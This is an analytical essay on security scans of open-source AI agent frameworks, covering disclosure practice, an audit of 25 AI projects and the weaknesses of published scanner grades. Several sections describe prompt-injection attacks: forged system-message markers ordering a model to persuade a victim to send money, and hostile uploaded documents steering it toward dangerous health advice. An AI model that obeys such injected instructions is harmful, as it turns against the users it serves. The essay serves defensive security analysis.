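# Community security scans of open-source AI agent frameworks: benefits, disclosure and the limits of reading code

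## What a read-only scan is and who acts on its findings

An agent framework is a code library for building programs in which a language model chooses actions and calls tools. Examples include LangChain, CrewAI and AutoGen. Their makers publish the source code, so anyone can check it for security flaws. Volunteers, academics, foundations and companies all do this, and many of them use read-only scans, which examine a project's public files without running the software, changing the repository or contacting a live service.

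The person who runs a scan can rarely fix the problems it finds. The maintainers, who review changes to the project and release new versions, have to fix them, and developers who have built on the framework must then install the new version. A scan is useful to the extent that it gives one of these groups something to act on.

### A tool that runs shell commands

A tool is an ordinary function that a developer offers to a model. In LangChain's *Tools*, a page of that framework's documentation, the division of labour is plain: the developer writes the function, and the model decides when to call it and with what arguments. Microsoft's *Agent Harness in Agent Framework* (2026) contains a good small example, written for Microsoft's own framework. Cut down to its core, it looks like this:

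```python
@tool(approval_mode="always_require")
def run_bash(command: str) -> str:
    done = subprocess.run(command, shell=True, capture_output=True, text=True)
    return done.stdout
```

The first line registers the function as a tool. The developer then gives it to an agent with a request to find out which version of Python the computer has. The model cannot run anything itself, so it returns the name `run_bash` and the text `python --version`. The program shows this to a person and waits for a "y". If the person approves, the function passes the text to the operating system's shell, which will execute almost any command.

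The call to `subprocess.run` is a sensitive operation, meaning code that can affect security. The route the model's text takes to that call is a data path. The request for approval is a guard, a check that restricts the operation.

Without the guard, the model's text goes straight to the shell. This is the default in Microsoft's framework, which runs tools without approval unless the developer requires it. Microsoft tells developers to treat any argument from the model as untrusted input. Even if the model isn't malicious, hidden instructions in a document the agent retrieves can shape the command. This attack is known as indirect prompt injection.

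### Shared code, and code that is dangerous on purpose

A mistake inside a framework can expose every agent program (an application built with the framework) that calls the faulty function, whereas a developer who forgets the approval setting exposes only one program. For *AGENTFLOW*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) collected 5,399 agent programs from GitHub, of which 3,823, about 71 percent, used LangChain or its sister library LangGraph. The search covered only five frameworks, so the share among all agent programs is probably lower. Cyata (2025), a security company, cited about 98 million downloads of LangChain in one month, but the number of users must be far smaller because automated build systems download the same package repeatedly.

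Frameworks offer some routes from a model to a shell as features, so a scanner that looks for every such route will also flag intended behavior. LangChain's *ShellToolMiddleware* describes a component that gives an agent a long-lived shell session. The default setting grants full access to the host machine, and LangChain recommends it for agents that already run inside a container or virtual machine. Developers who want more isolation can choose a setting that starts a separate container for each run. Reporting to LangChain that "model output reaches a shell" here would be correct but would tell the maintainers nothing new.

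A project's threat model determines whether a behavior is a feature or a flaw. It states whom the project trusts, what it protects and what it leaves to the user. LangChain leaves much to developers, who should restrict an agent's permissions, sandbox it where appropriate, and assume that a model may use any access it has. Strands Agents, an open-source agent toolkit, gives criteria that an outsider can test. For its shell, it counts reaching a file outside the permitted folders or extracting a protected credential as a security issue. Without such criteria, the person running a scan and the maintainer can agree on what the code does and still disagree about whether anything is wrong with it.

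### Six ways to read a repository

Read-only scans differ greatly in depth. The table runs from the shallowest to the deepest.

| Kind of reading | Takes in | Puts out |
|---|---|---|
| Project metadata | File names, release dates, contributor records, presence of a security policy | A checklist or score for the project |
| Dependency lists | Files that name the packages a project uses, with versions | Packages with a publicly known vulnerability |
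| Leaked secrets | Current files and the history of past changes | Places that hold something shaped like a password or access key |
| Pattern matching | Source code, as text or parsed syntax | File and line of each match with a rule |
| Tracing of data paths | Parsed source code, a list of inputs and a list of sensitive operations | Routes from an input to an operation, with any visible guard |
| Reading by a language model | Source files, a prompt and ideally the threat model | A written account of a suspected flaw |

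Metadata can show that a project publishes instructions for reporting flaws, but not that its code is sound. A dependency scan can identify specific known flaws. OSV's *CVE-2025-68664*, an entry in an open database of vulnerabilities, lists LangChain 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 as the fixed versions, so a tool can flag a project that lists version 1.2.4 among its dependencies. The match shows that the project includes the flawed package, but not that it ever calls the flawed function. A dependency scan also cannot find a flaw that nobody has catalogued. A secret scan can find a leaked key, but someone must try the key against the live service to learn whether it still works, and the scan is then no longer read-only.

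Pattern matching is the first kind of reading that would flag `run_bash`. Trustabl's *LangChain / LangGraph policy index*, a catalogue of scanning rules, includes one for any LangChain tool whose body starts a subprocess, and rates a match "high". As worded, the rule applies whether or not the tool is carefully guarded.

Cui (2026), in *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, illustrates the problem with three tools that contain the same command-execution call. The first passes the agent's input directly to the shell. The second overwrites the input with a fixed value, so the agent cannot influence the command. The third checks the input against an allowlist of permitted values. Pattern matching produces the same finding for all three. Tracing the value from the call back through its assignments to its source distinguishes them, but does not show whether the allowlist is adequate.

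Tracing is harder in agent frameworks than in ordinary software. A developer may connect an agent to a tool by putting the tool's name in a list, and two agents may exchange information through shared memory, without an explicit function call in the code. Wang and colleagues therefore built definitions of 143 constructs from five frameworks into their analysis tool, AgentFlow. It turns each program into a graph and searches for routes from a prompt, through an agent, to the arguments of a sensitive tool. The graph contains every route the program permits, including some that a model may never take. A manual check of the results found both false alarms and missed cases.

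A language model can read code without any such preparation. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Kubernetes and other infrastructure projects, recommends that maintainers have an AI agent rank the source files by how likely they are to contain a vulnerability, then go through them one at a time and write up the most serious problem in each. CNCF reports that this works with widely available commercial models. It also warns that people with no expertise can now produce convincing but invalid reports with hardly any effort. A fluent description of an attack is easier to mistake for a checked finding than a line number from a pattern matcher is.

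### From a finding to an attack

Claims about security flaws come in four strengths, and much of the confusion about scans arises when people quote a number for claims of one strength as if it applied to claims of another.

A **finding** is anything a scanner reports, before anyone has confirmed that it is a flaw. All six kinds of reading produce findings.

A finding becomes a **reproduced behaviour** when someone makes the suspected behaviour happen in a controlled run of the software. Cui did this in isolated runs, sometimes replacing the real effects with harmless stand-ins so that testing a dangerous command would not execute it. The run has to involve the project itself. CNCF complains about demonstrations that copy a fragment of a project into a new script and attack the script. These show a weakness in the copy, and CNCF takes them as a hint that the real application may be safe.

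A **vulnerability** is a flaw that an attacker can use, under stated assumptions about deployment, to do what the software should prevent. Reproducing a behavior is not enough to establish a vulnerability. Anyone can reproduce `run_bash` executing a command, since that is its purpose. Establishing a vulnerability also requires identifying who controls the input, which guards stand in the way, and what the attacker gains that they did not already have. In CNCF's example, only an administrator can run the software, so letting the administrator perform administrative actions is not a vulnerability. If a tester got `run_bash` to execute a command without anyone typing "y", that would be a vulnerability, because the approval setting exists to prevent this.

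An **observed attack** requires evidence from outside the laboratory, such as server logs, captured malware or a victim's account, that somebody has used the flaw against a real target. Reading source code cannot provide that evidence. A lack of evidence does not show that a flaw is harmless, because attackers do not announce their attacks and many victims keep no useful logs.

### One report, from private contact to advisory

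Coordinated disclosure means telling the maintainers about a flaw privately first and publishing it after a fix or an agreed deadline. The disclosure of a flaw in LangChain's core library is an example of this process working well.

LangChain converts some of its internal objects to a storage format, marks them with the key `lc`, and rebuilds them later. The functions that wrote the stored form did not escape that key when it appeared in outside data, so the library could later treat that data as one of its own objects and, in some configurations, expose passwords or access keys. A researcher at Cyata found this largely by reading the code, starting from operations that could do harm and working backwards to see whether an attacker could reach them, much as a tracing tool does. The flaw was a missing step, which is hard to find by pattern matching because there is no bad line to match.

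LangChain's maintainers received a private report on 4 December 2025 through huntr, a platform that handled LangChain's payments for reported flaws, and acknowledged it the next day. The next step is triage, in which maintainers decide whether a report is valid, whether the problem falls within their threat model, and how urgent it is. CNCF advises maintainers to have a clear explanation, a working demonstration and a severity rating before passing a report to the code's owner.

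LangChain's developers fixed the flaw in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 by adding the missing step. They also changed a default that had let the library read secrets from the computer's environment while rebuilding objects. So even a documented, deliberate setting can be a poor one, and a report about a flaw can prompt maintainers to reconsider it.

The advisory, the public notice of a vulnerability, came last. The entry in the international CVE catalogue, MITRE's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025), lists a severity of 9.3 out of 10 and a publication time late on 23 December, UTC. Until then the report had been under embargo, meaning that those involved kept the flaw secret. The entry also includes an assessment dated the following day from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA marked the flaw "poc", for proof of concept, which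 means that a demonstration existed and the agency had recorded no attack. An assessment made that early provides little evidence about the months that followed.

Cyata published a technical account after the advisory but withheld a ready-made exploit to give users time to upgrade. They needed that time because an advisory does not protect users until they upgrade, and an open-source project's fix is public, so an attacker can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw.

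The researcher received a bounty of $4,000, whereas LangChain had previously paid at most $125. LangChain's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* requires anyone who finds a flaw by automated scanning to validate it by hand and demonstrate its impact before submitting it. The policy also sets target times for a reply.

### What a scanner can do with the results

Of the four choices, reporting privately takes the most work for everyone involved. Whoever runs the scan has to check the findings, and maintainers have to read the report. According to CNCF, evaluating a single report takes hours to days, often out of a volunteer's spare time.

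A scanner can instead publish a score or a list of findings for each named project. Users can then compare frameworks, and maintainers feel some pressure to respond. But attackers see the results at the same time as everyone else, and if the findings are unconfirmed, maintainers may have to publicly defend an intended feature that the scan reported as a flaw.

Publishing only totals avoids naming anyone. Wang and colleagues gave the number of programs in which their tool found risky routes, broken down by framework and type of effect. Researchers can learn from such figures which mistakes are common, but developers can't learn whether their own programs are affected. Totals may also hide less than they seem to. Cui withheld the details of flaws still under disclosure but published the analysis tool and the full list of repositories, so a reader with a free hour can regenerate the raw findings.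 Withholding only those details seems reasonable, since the sensitive information is which findings are real and how to trigger them.

Finally, the person who ran the scan can choose not to report a finding. This may be considerate when the finding is weak and nobody intends to check it, and CNCF asks people not to file reports they are unwilling to follow up. But if the vulnerability is real, not reporting it leaves every user exposed until someone else finds it.

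A research group may combine these choices by reporting its confirmed cases privately, publishing totals for the rest, and saying nothing about findings it never examined.

The basic case for outside scanning holds whichever of these a scanner picks. Anyone can inspect public code without permission, and doing so now takes very little time or equipment. Cui processed 67 repositories containing 37,542 source files in 50.8 minutes on a single laptop. Cui also recorded the exact version of each repository, so another person can run the same analysis on the same files and dispute the result. Attackers can read the code too, and the flaw that Cyata reported had been in one of the most closely studied agent frameworks for two and a half years.

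## An unannounced audit of 25 AI projects, reported without attribution

In late 2024 the security firm Ada Logics audited 25 open-source AI projects without telling the maintainers beforehand. Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that pays for open-source security work, funded the audit, and the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which organizes such audits, supported it. In *A security health check of 25 popular open source AI/LLM projects*, the two auditors, Korczynski and Korczynski, list the projects and give totals but do not reveal which project had which problem.

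The auditors chose projects for their popularity, their activity on GitHub and their relevance to building AI software. The list includes LangChain, LlamaIndex, Flowise and AutoGPT, programs for running models locally, such as Ollama and llama.cpp, and several training libraries. The projects had between 1,900 and 172,000 stars (GitHub's bookmarks). The auditors class only LangChain and LlamaIndex as frameworks, so their totals describe AI software in general. The projects are also not fully independent of each other. Eight carry the name of one company, Hugging Face, so a habit shared across that company's projects could shift a total by eight.

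### What the public files showed

Much of the audit needed only the projects' public files and history.

| Practice | Result across the 25 projects |
|---|---|
| Security policy | 16 had none, 9 had an informative one |
| Static analysis for security (automated examination of code without running it) | 19 had none, 5 had some, 1 ran it on every change |
| Dependencies with known vulnerabilities | 20 had at least one, 5 of them had 100 or more |
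| Automatic dependency updates | 11 used them |
| Approval of every change by two other maintainers | None did this consistently |
| Activity | 21 active, 2 partly active, 2 inactive |

The missing security policies matter most to people scanning from outside. A policy gives them a private way to reach the maintainers, often an email address or a form named in a file called SECURITY.md. Without one, a person who finds a flaw has to find a maintainer's own address or ask in public for a private contact, which already hints that something is wrong. Describing the flaw in a public issue tells attackers at the same time as maintainers. A policy can also protect the researcher. On its *Responsible Disclosure* page, LangChain promises not to take legal action against people who follow its rules in good faith.

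Korczynski and Korczynski reported their findings privately to each team. They don't explain how they reached the teams that had published no address, though other researchers could use that information. Even a report that arrives may go unread. One group that Alpha-Omega (2025) funds found that maintainers often ignore automated reports and care a lot about knowing that a person is putting time into the exchange.

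The dependency figures probably overstate the danger in a few projects, where nearly all the vulnerable packages belonged to example code that users seldom deploy. The auditors still object to these packages because an attacker can target developers who run the examples.

To pass the auditors' code review test, a project needed two maintainers, neither of whom wrote the change, to approve every pull request (a proposed change to the code). None of the 25 projects passed, partly because the standard is strict. A project with only two maintainers fails whenever one of them writes the code. But many projects also merged changes that nobody had reviewed, which is harder to excuse.

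### Ten vulnerabilities in a hundred hours

The auditors spent four hours manually reviewing each project's code, 100 hours in all. They first worked out who uses the project, how those users are likely to deploy it, how much it trusts them and where untrusted input comes in. They then looked for critical flaws, both traditional ones and those on a 2024 list of the top ten risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a security nonprofit.

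The auditors found and privately reported ten AI-specific vulnerabilities, a good rate of one for every ten hours of reading. Thirteen of the projects had published vulnerabilities in the previous two years, but only one of those vulnerabilities fell into an OWASP AI category. The other twelve projects had published none, and the auditors found no sign that anyone had done security work on them. This suggests that projects with no published vulnerabilities often haven't been checked for them.

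The audit's yield of ten flaws roughly indicates how much a short review can find, but not how many flaws remain. Suppose that four hours of reading catches any given flaw with probability *p*. Ten discoveries then suggest a total of about 10/*p*, which is 20 flaws if *p* is one half and 200 if *p* is one in twenty. The audit doesn't establish the value of *p*. A second team could help estimate it by reviewing the same code independently and counting how many of the first team's ten flaws it also found, though the estimated total would still miss flaws that are hard for everyone to spot.

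A clean result is also weak evidence that a project is secure. The ten AI-specific vulnerabilities were spread across at most ten projects, so reviewers found none in at least 15 projects after four hours. If *p*, the chance of finding a given flaw, is one in five, a review will miss all the flaws in a project with three of them about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

For the larger projects, *p* was probably low. Debian's early 2026 package of llama.cpp holds about 354,000 lines of C++. The project was smaller when the auditors saw it, but reading even half that much in four hours would mean reading more than 700 lines a minute. The vulnerabilities published for Flowise also hint at a low *p*. stack.watch's *Flowise Flowiseai Flowise* lists 10 for 2024 and 48 for 2026 by late June, though some of these may be in newer code.

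### Unfiltered markers and a harmful document

Several of the ten vulnerabilities came from how programs assembled their prompts. A chat model typically receives one long string, in which special markers show where each message begins and ends and whether it comes from a user or the system. System messages carry the developer's instructions, and the model is supposed to give them more weight than user messages.

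One application pasted outside text between these markers without removing any markers already in that text. An attacker could therefore write a message that closed itself early, opened a system message containing an order, and then opened an ordinary message again so that the rest of the string still looked right. In the auditors' example, the order was to persuade the victim to send money. The model could not reliably distinguish the forged system message from a real one.

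This closely resembles the flaw Cyata found in LangChain's core library, which failed to escape the reserved key `lc`. In both cases, outside data contained a marker that the program reserved for its own use, and there is a specific place in the code where a developer can add the missing step.

In the second example, the auditors could not point to a line of code that caused the problem. The application lets a user upload documents and images and then ask a model about them. An analyst might load PDF files that other people wrote. If an attacker controls one of those files, its contents enter the model's context with all the rest, and the application does nothing to limit their influence. The auditors found this by asking what the application was for and whose files it would handle, which a pattern matcher cannot do.

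Whether this counts as a vulnerability is debatable. The application exists to process untrusted files and has no defense against a hostile one, so an attacker can use its main function to harm the user. But Korczynski and Korczynski concede that no current mechanism prevents such attacks. The maintainers can warn users or restrict what the program does with an answer, but they can't fix the problem as they could fix the unfiltered markers. Some projects would reject the report outright. llama.cpp's security policy, for instance, does not treat prompt injection as a vulnerability in the project and leaves defense against it to the user.

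Two more of the ten vulnerabilities raise a similar question about what to count. In both cases, the application downloaded outside data, for training or for the model's context, without verifying that it was the expected data. An attacker who took over the server could substitute something harmful. The auditors found no project among the 25 that checked a signature, a checksum or any other proof of origin, but they counted this as a vulnerability only in the two cases where it clearly violated the project's threat model. A reviewer with a different idea of what each project promises its users could have reached a different total from the same code.

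### Where the auditors ran the software

For the harmful document, the auditors did more than read the code. They got the model to give dangerous health advice, leave out parts of the user's data and make recommendations that contradicted the rest of it. These tests reproduced the suspected behavior, but whose job it is to prevent it is still disputed.

The auditors went beyond reading code for one unnamed project, which was written in a language that does not protect against memory errors. They added fuzz tests, which run the code on large numbers of generated inputs to try to make it fail. They then connected the tests to OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes more than 1,000 open-source projects, according to CNCF's *Fuzzing handbook*. The new tests have found nearly 50 bugs, at least ten of them relevant to security.

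Fuzzing one project found at least as many security-relevant bugs as 100 hours of reading code found AI-specific vulnerabilities across all 25. The two methods find largely different problems, since fuzzing mostly catches crashes and memory errors and would not detect bad health advice. But the comparison gives some idea of how much a short reading misses. Only two of the 25 projects had their own fuzz tests, and neither ran them continuously.

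Fuzzing also leaves some code untested. *Fuzz introspector* (2026), a public OSS-Fuzz report on llama.cpp, shows that a fuzz test of the grammar-parsing code had exercised about 14 percent of the 285 functions it could reach.

### What withholding the names protects

Korczynski and Korczynski left findings unattributed "to protect confidentiality and avoid unnecessary exposure". This is a sound reason for the ten vulnerabilities while the maintainers are working on fixes, because an attacker who knew that a particular project mishandled message markers could find the flaw in an afternoon. Leaving out project names also spares maintainers who never asked for an audit from having to answer for it in public.

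The reason for anonymity is much weaker for the rest of the results, because anyone can open a repository and see whether it has a security policy or when somebody last merged a change. Withholding names here mainly protects projects from embarrassment, and publishing them might have prompted a maintainer to take ten minutes to write a policy.

Reporting the findings without attribution harms users of the flawed projects. They know that up to ten of 25 named projects had an AI-specific vulnerability, but not whether theirs is one of them, which versions are affected or whether a fix exists. By contrast, before the later audit of vLLM, a program for serving language models, OSTIF's founder, Derek, asked the community in *Potential collaboration on a security audit of vLLM*. One flaw from that audit let an attacker get past the login. CERT.UG (2026) published a security alert that lists versions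 0.3.0 through 0.21.x as affected and 0.22.0 as fixed, which users can act on in a few minutes.

Two of the 25 projects were inactive, which the auditors defined as merging few or no changes and not answering questions. If one of the ten vulnerabilities is in an inactive project, a private report will probably not lead to a fix. In that case, continuing to keep the vulnerability private helps attackers more than users.

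The audit also leaves open whether the maintainers accepted the ten reports or fixed anything. This is unusual for the organizations involved. OSTIF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) counts 231 findings with security impact from that year's audits and gives fix rates by severity: 100 percent for the 50 rated medium or higher, and 80 percent for the rest. Such rates identify nobody, so the auditors could have included them without breaking confidentiality.

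### How totals can identify a project

The auditors' table names all 25 projects, although the column is headed "Project name (REDACTED)". Perhaps an earlier version hid the names and nobody changed the heading. Hiding them would have achieved little, because the table also gives each project's type and star count. One project has 172,000 stars, for example, and very few AI agents have that many.

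Once the names are public, readers can attribute some totals to individual projects. The auditors reported that none of the 25 projects consistently required two approvals, so they have in effect said this of LangChain and Ollama.

Totals for small groups can also reveal which projects have vulnerabilities. The auditors sort the projects into 12 types, seven of which contain a single project. If a table broke the ten vulnerabilities down by type, an entry reading "LLM app builder: 1" would identify Flowise, the only project of that type. LangChain and LlamaIndex are the only two "LLM frameworks", and each team knows whether it received a report, so a total of one would let each team work out whether the other had received one. A scanner who wants to publish totals by category without identifying projects has to either merge the small categories or keep the list of projects private, in which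 case nobody can check the work.

Outsiders can check only part of the published audit. They can look through a repository's history to see whether it had a security policy at the time. LangChain's *Updated security policy*, a proposed change that was public by May 2024, already gives an email address for private reports, so LangChain was presumably among the nine projects with a policy. The dependency counts are harder to reproduce because they depend on the date, the tool and whether example code is included. The auditors also did not publish the exact versions they examined, whereas Cui later did so for 67 repositories. Outsiders cannot check the ten vulnerabilities.

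The auditors could have published the policy, review and dependency results project by project, with versions and dates, and withheld only the ten vulnerabilities until the maintainers had issued fixes and advisories.

### What the projects have changed since

The totals are now about two years old. Alpha-Omega's *Monthly Report October 2024* (2024) announced that an "audit of top AI libraries" had finished, and it was very likely referring to this audit.

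GitHub's 2026 report *Securing the AI software supply chain* covers 67 projects that took part in the company's Secure Open Source Fund, 99 percent of which finished with GitHub's core security features switched on. This figure doesn't show progress since the earlier audit, which found 19 projects without static analysis, because none of the audit's 25 projects is among the 67. Despite the report's title, most of the 67 are general software, such as the programming language Python, the download tool curl and the web library jQuery.

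The two groups also came to be examined in different ways. Maintainers apply to GitHub's fund, so they already want to improve their security. According to GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security*, each project receives $10,000 and a three-week course, with the last $4,000 depending on check-ins after six and twelve months. The results show what willing maintainers can do with money and teaching, but not what happened to projects that received an unexpected report from a stranger.

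Three of the 25 joined the fund in other rounds. According to GitHub's *Securing the supply chain at scale*, Ollama's maintainers worked through the threats to each part of their system and removed unused dependencies. The AutoGPT team added CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis tool, to every pull request on its main platform, rewrote its security policy and set up a procedure for handling incidents. These changes address the kinds of gaps the audit had counted, although GitHub does not mention the audit as a reason for them. LangChain joined in 2026, and GitHub gives no separate results for it.

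Projects have also changed their reporting rules on their own. LangChain now takes reports through Intigriti, a bug bounty platform, and aims to reply within four business days and assess a report within 15. By early 2026, the llama.cpp project offered a private reporting form and asked reporters to wait at least 90 days before publishing. Its security policy also required a working demonstration of the flaw and ruled out reports written entirely by AI.

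The project had narrowed that policy shortly before, on 11 January 2026, when it adopted a proposal from a contributor, ngxson (2026), to "narrow down the scope of what we consider a vulnerability". The policy now excludes the server's web interface, its experimental features and bugs that only let an attacker knock the server offline. The project tells people who find such problems to report them as ordinary issues, which anyone can read.

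## Community scanners that publish percentages and grades

The auditors did not name the 25 projects in their findings. Many others who scan AI code publish a grade for each named framework, or one percentage for a batch of repositories. These results are hard to interpret because their scanners count very different things.

### Grades for how a project is run

Some grades are based mostly on how a project is run and very little on its code. Scorecard, a free tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), runs about 18 checks on a repository, such as whether it has a security policy and whether maintainers review changes before merging them. Each check is scored from 0 to 10. According to OpenSSF, the overall score is a weighted average, with weights of 10 for critical checks, 7.5 for high, 5 for medium and 2.5 for low.

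Rezilion (2023), a company that sold supply chain security software, ran Scorecard on 50 popular generative AI projects and announced that the most popular ones present "a high security risk to organizations". The average score was 4.6 out of 10. Techzine reported a score of 3.7 for Auto-GPT, an early agent program and the most popular project in the set.

The choice of projects explains part of that average. According to SiliconANGLE's *Security threats of AI large language models are mounting* (2023), Rezilion picked recently created projects with 3,000 stars, and many of the poor scores came from projects that were new and not well maintained. One Scorecard check tests whether a project is at least 90 days old and maintained. A two-month-old project fails it, however careful its team is. If all 18 checks give a result, their weights add up to 105, so failing this one lowers the score by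 10 × 7.5/105, or about 0.7 points.

OpenSSF warns that the checks produce false positives and false negatives, and that the average doesn't show which practices a repository follows. The individual results are more useful. Rezilion found projects whose automated build scripts checked out untrusted code or wrote secrets to a log, and a maintainer can fix either problem.

In *LibVulnWatch*, Wu, Cho and colleagues (2025) used a language model to grade software libraries. The system searches repositories, documentation and vulnerability databases, then scores each library from 1 (high risk) to 5 (low risk) in five areas: license, security, maintenance, dependencies and regulatory documents. They applied it to 20 libraries, nine of them agent frameworks. The published totals range from 9 to 15 out of 25.

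Wu and colleagues count missing information as high risk. Scorecard is more lenient and marks an inconclusive check −1 so that it doesn't lower the average, as *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (2022) explains. Under Wu and colleagues' rules, all 20 libraries got the lowest mark for dependencies and 17 got the lowest mark for security, so the ranking depends mostly on licenses, maintenance and paperwork. A library also needs two years without a published vulnerability to earn the top security mark, which favors projects that nobody has examined.

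One questionable score can change a library's ranking considerably. LangGraph's repository carries the permissive MIT license, but the system connected it to LangChain's terms of use and gave it a 1 for licensing. A 5 would have moved it from joint last to a tie with PyTorch. Wu and colleagues used a language model to compare the reports with Scorecard's output, and they do not describe a person checking the findings.

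### Counting repositories with a finding

Inkog is a static analyzer for agent code that traces paths from user input through a model call to a tool. A developer who posts as cloakmaster introduced it in *We scanned 53 AI agent repos. 80% had security issues*. Inkog reported at least one finding in 42 of the 53 repositories and at least one critical finding in 20 of them. The most common finding was a tool call that executes code without human oversight, followed by an agent loop with no exit condition.

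Inkog's *State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026) covered a later, larger scan. The company used 40 GitHub searches to collect 391 repositories with at least 20 stars. It reported 8,050 findings, with at least one in 85.2 percent of the repositories. The report's title gives a figure of more than 500 projects, but its totals cover only 391, so the sample size is unclear.

Inkog ran every detector without filtering, so weak matches count toward the headline as much as strong ones. One detector, "Infinite Loop", produced 3,312 of the 8,050 findings. In its executive summary, Inkog does not state how many findings a person confirmed, but it reports that 26.1 percent of repositories "failed" the human oversight article of the EU's AI Act. That article covers high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends on its use, which a repository often cannot show.

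The share of repositories with a finding has a further problem, which would remain even if Inkog's detectors were quite good. Suppose a scanner raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of files, independently of each other. The chance of at least one false alarm in a repository of *n* files is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance of at least one false alarm is about 5 percent for a repository with 50 files, 63 percent for 1,000 files and 95 percent for 3,000 files, though none of these repositories contains a flaw. If two teams are equally careful, the one with more code is also more likely to have at least one real flaw. A batch of large, popular repositories will therefore look worse on this measure than a batch of small ones.

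A small error rate can produce an alarming headline. If every repository had 500 files and no flaws, a scanner that wrongly flagged one file in 260 would still report findings in 85 percent of them. This calculation is only a guide, because real false alarms tend to cluster: one bad rule can misfire dozens of times in the same project. Scanner operators could avoid the problem by checking a random sample of findings by hand and publishing the precision, the share that prove correct.

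*AI Agent Security Radar* (Agent/MCP Audit Sprint, 2026) reports a scan of 90 selected text files from each of eight popular repositories, with no code executed. Because the sample size is constant, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per file would give each repository the same 9 percent chance of at least one false alarm. But 90 files would be only 8 percent of a repository with 1,084, and a guard would appear to be missing if it was in a file that the scanner didn't fetch.

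The Radar scans for risky features, such as remote listeners and code that writes data, and for signs of protection, such as login checks and tests. Agent/MCP Audit Sprint calls its scores "heuristic triage signals" and says they are not confirmed vulnerabilities. Nobody validates the free results by hand, but the same page offers a $1,000 human audit for that purpose.

### Grades from matching code

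Warden is a free scanner that looks for 17 kinds of control in a project, such as audit logs, human approval and protection of credentials. SharkRouter publishes its grades for 11 named projects, ten of which fall in the lowest band, "ungoverned".

*Warden*, the documentation published by the scanner's current owner, WhiteFinSec, describes the scoring rules. A project earns up to 235 points for patterns that Warden recognizes in its code, and Warden converts the points to a grade out of 100. A generic match such as `import logging` earns one point, and a specific name such as `audit_log_tamper_proof` earns three. Each critical finding deducts two points, with total deductions capped at 60 percent of the points earned. Controls that Warden doesn't detect score zero. WhiteFinSec concedes that the scanner detects patterns, not whether controls are enforced, and that a framework that uses its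 own terms may score lower despite having equivalent controls.

| Project | Files read | Findings | Critical findings | Grade out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 1,084 | 2,171 | 21 | 19 |
| Langflow | one subfolder | 119 | 21 | 18 |
| MetaGPT | 913 | 447 | 11 | 11 |
| AutoGen | 92 | 170 | 44 | 6 |

The samples are not comparable. SharkRouter (2026) scanned 913 files of MetaGPT, but only one subfolder of Langflow and one sub-package of AutoGen. Controls elsewhere in AutoGen could not earn any points.

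AutoGen's 44 critical findings are less alarming than they look. Of these, 38 come from one rule about executing code outside a Docker container, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer. Of those 38, 22 are in test files, always within the first seven lines, where Python files usually import libraries. Others are in files named for logging and images. The rule apparently flags any file that imports AutoGen, whether or not the file executes code, and AutoGen's own files import it.

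AutoGen's grade would still be low without any critical findings. It ended with 15 points, and since deductions stop at 60 percent, it earned at most about 37 points before deductions, equivalent to 16 out of 100. The grade is low mostly because of controls that Warden didn't find in the core of a general-purpose library.

CrewAI's critical findings have similar weaknesses. Fourteen of the 21 are in test files. Two more are database passwords flagged as exposed in a file called `.env.test`. SharkRouter masks part of each password, and the visible part ends in "fake".

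The best grade, 61, went to VigIA, a much less familiar framework written in C#. SharkRouter gives it 92 of 235 points, which is 39 percent. The published 61 matches 92 out of 150, the maximum for the 11 categories in which VigIA scored any points. AutoGen and CrewAI did not get this adjustment, and VigIA would drop a band without it. Release notes on devops-actions' *Warden AI Governance Scan* (2026) also list VigIA as a "calibration reference", which suggests that Warden's developer tuned the C# scanner with VigIA in mind.

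Two posts by razashariff use a simpler set of rules to grade frameworks against OWASP's list of ten risks for AI agents. *We Scanned 39 AI Agent Frameworks Against OWASP Agentic AI Top 10* reports 13 fails, 17 warnings and 9 passes. *We Scanned 27 AI Agent Frameworks Against OWASP Agentic AI Top 10* reports nine of each. OWASP wrote the list but did not grade the frameworks. Its own 2026 report counts published security advisories instead, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*.

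One of the scanner's 12 rules marks `exec`, `eval` and `os.system`, which can all run code or commands, as critical. Open Interpreter scores 80 out of 100 for risk, although razashariff acknowledges that it is designed to run commands on the user's computer. Neither post reports a manual check. A pass is no more informative, because a library that mostly carries messages to and from a model has little reason to call `exec`. The author nonetheless credits three passing toolkits, including Anthropic's, with security constraints "from the start".

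### One framework, several grades

Several frameworks appear in more than one of these rankings. Higher numbers are better in the first two columns of grades, and lower numbers are better in the last column.

| Framework | Wu and colleagues, out of 25 | SharkRouter, out of 100 | razashariff, risk out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaIndex | 13 | 13 | 3 (pass) |
| LangChain | 11 | 13 | 26 (warning) |
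| CrewAI | 11 | 19 | 23 (warning) |
| AutoGen | not graded | 6 | 23 (warning) |
| MetaGPT | 13 | 11 | 50 (fail) |
| Browser Use | 14 | not graded | 60 (fail) |

LlamaIndex passes one scan almost perfectly but is rated "ungoverned" in another. CrewAI and AutoGen tie in the last column, but SharkRouter gives CrewAI a grade three times as high as AutoGen's. Browser Use, which lets an agent operate a web browser, shares second place among the 20 libraries that Wu and colleagues graded but fails the OWASP-based scan.

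These results are compatible because the graders measured different things. Wu and colleagues gave Browser Use full marks for its license and 4 out of 5 for maintenance, which offset a 1 for security. The OWASP-based rules penalize dangerous calls and don't cover licenses. Warden gives points for controls, so LlamaIndex can score very low even if it contains few dangerous calls.

A scanner's starting score affects the result as much as its rules do. Drako, a similar scanner, starts every project at 100 and deducts points for each finding (15 if critical, 8 if high), with a cap for each severity. An empty folder would get a perfect score from Drako and close to zero from Warden. Applying Drako's deductions to Warden's findings would give VigIA at least 92, an A, and give CrewAI and AutoGen 0 each.

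### What the graders sell

Most of these scanners are free, but their authors usually offer something else as well. The *Inkog* listing on G2, a software review site, prices both the command-line tool and the cloud service at $0, while Inkog puts its compliance reports under "Enterprise Features". The post on 39 frameworks goes straight from the grades to MCPS, the author's own free security layer for connections between agents and tools.

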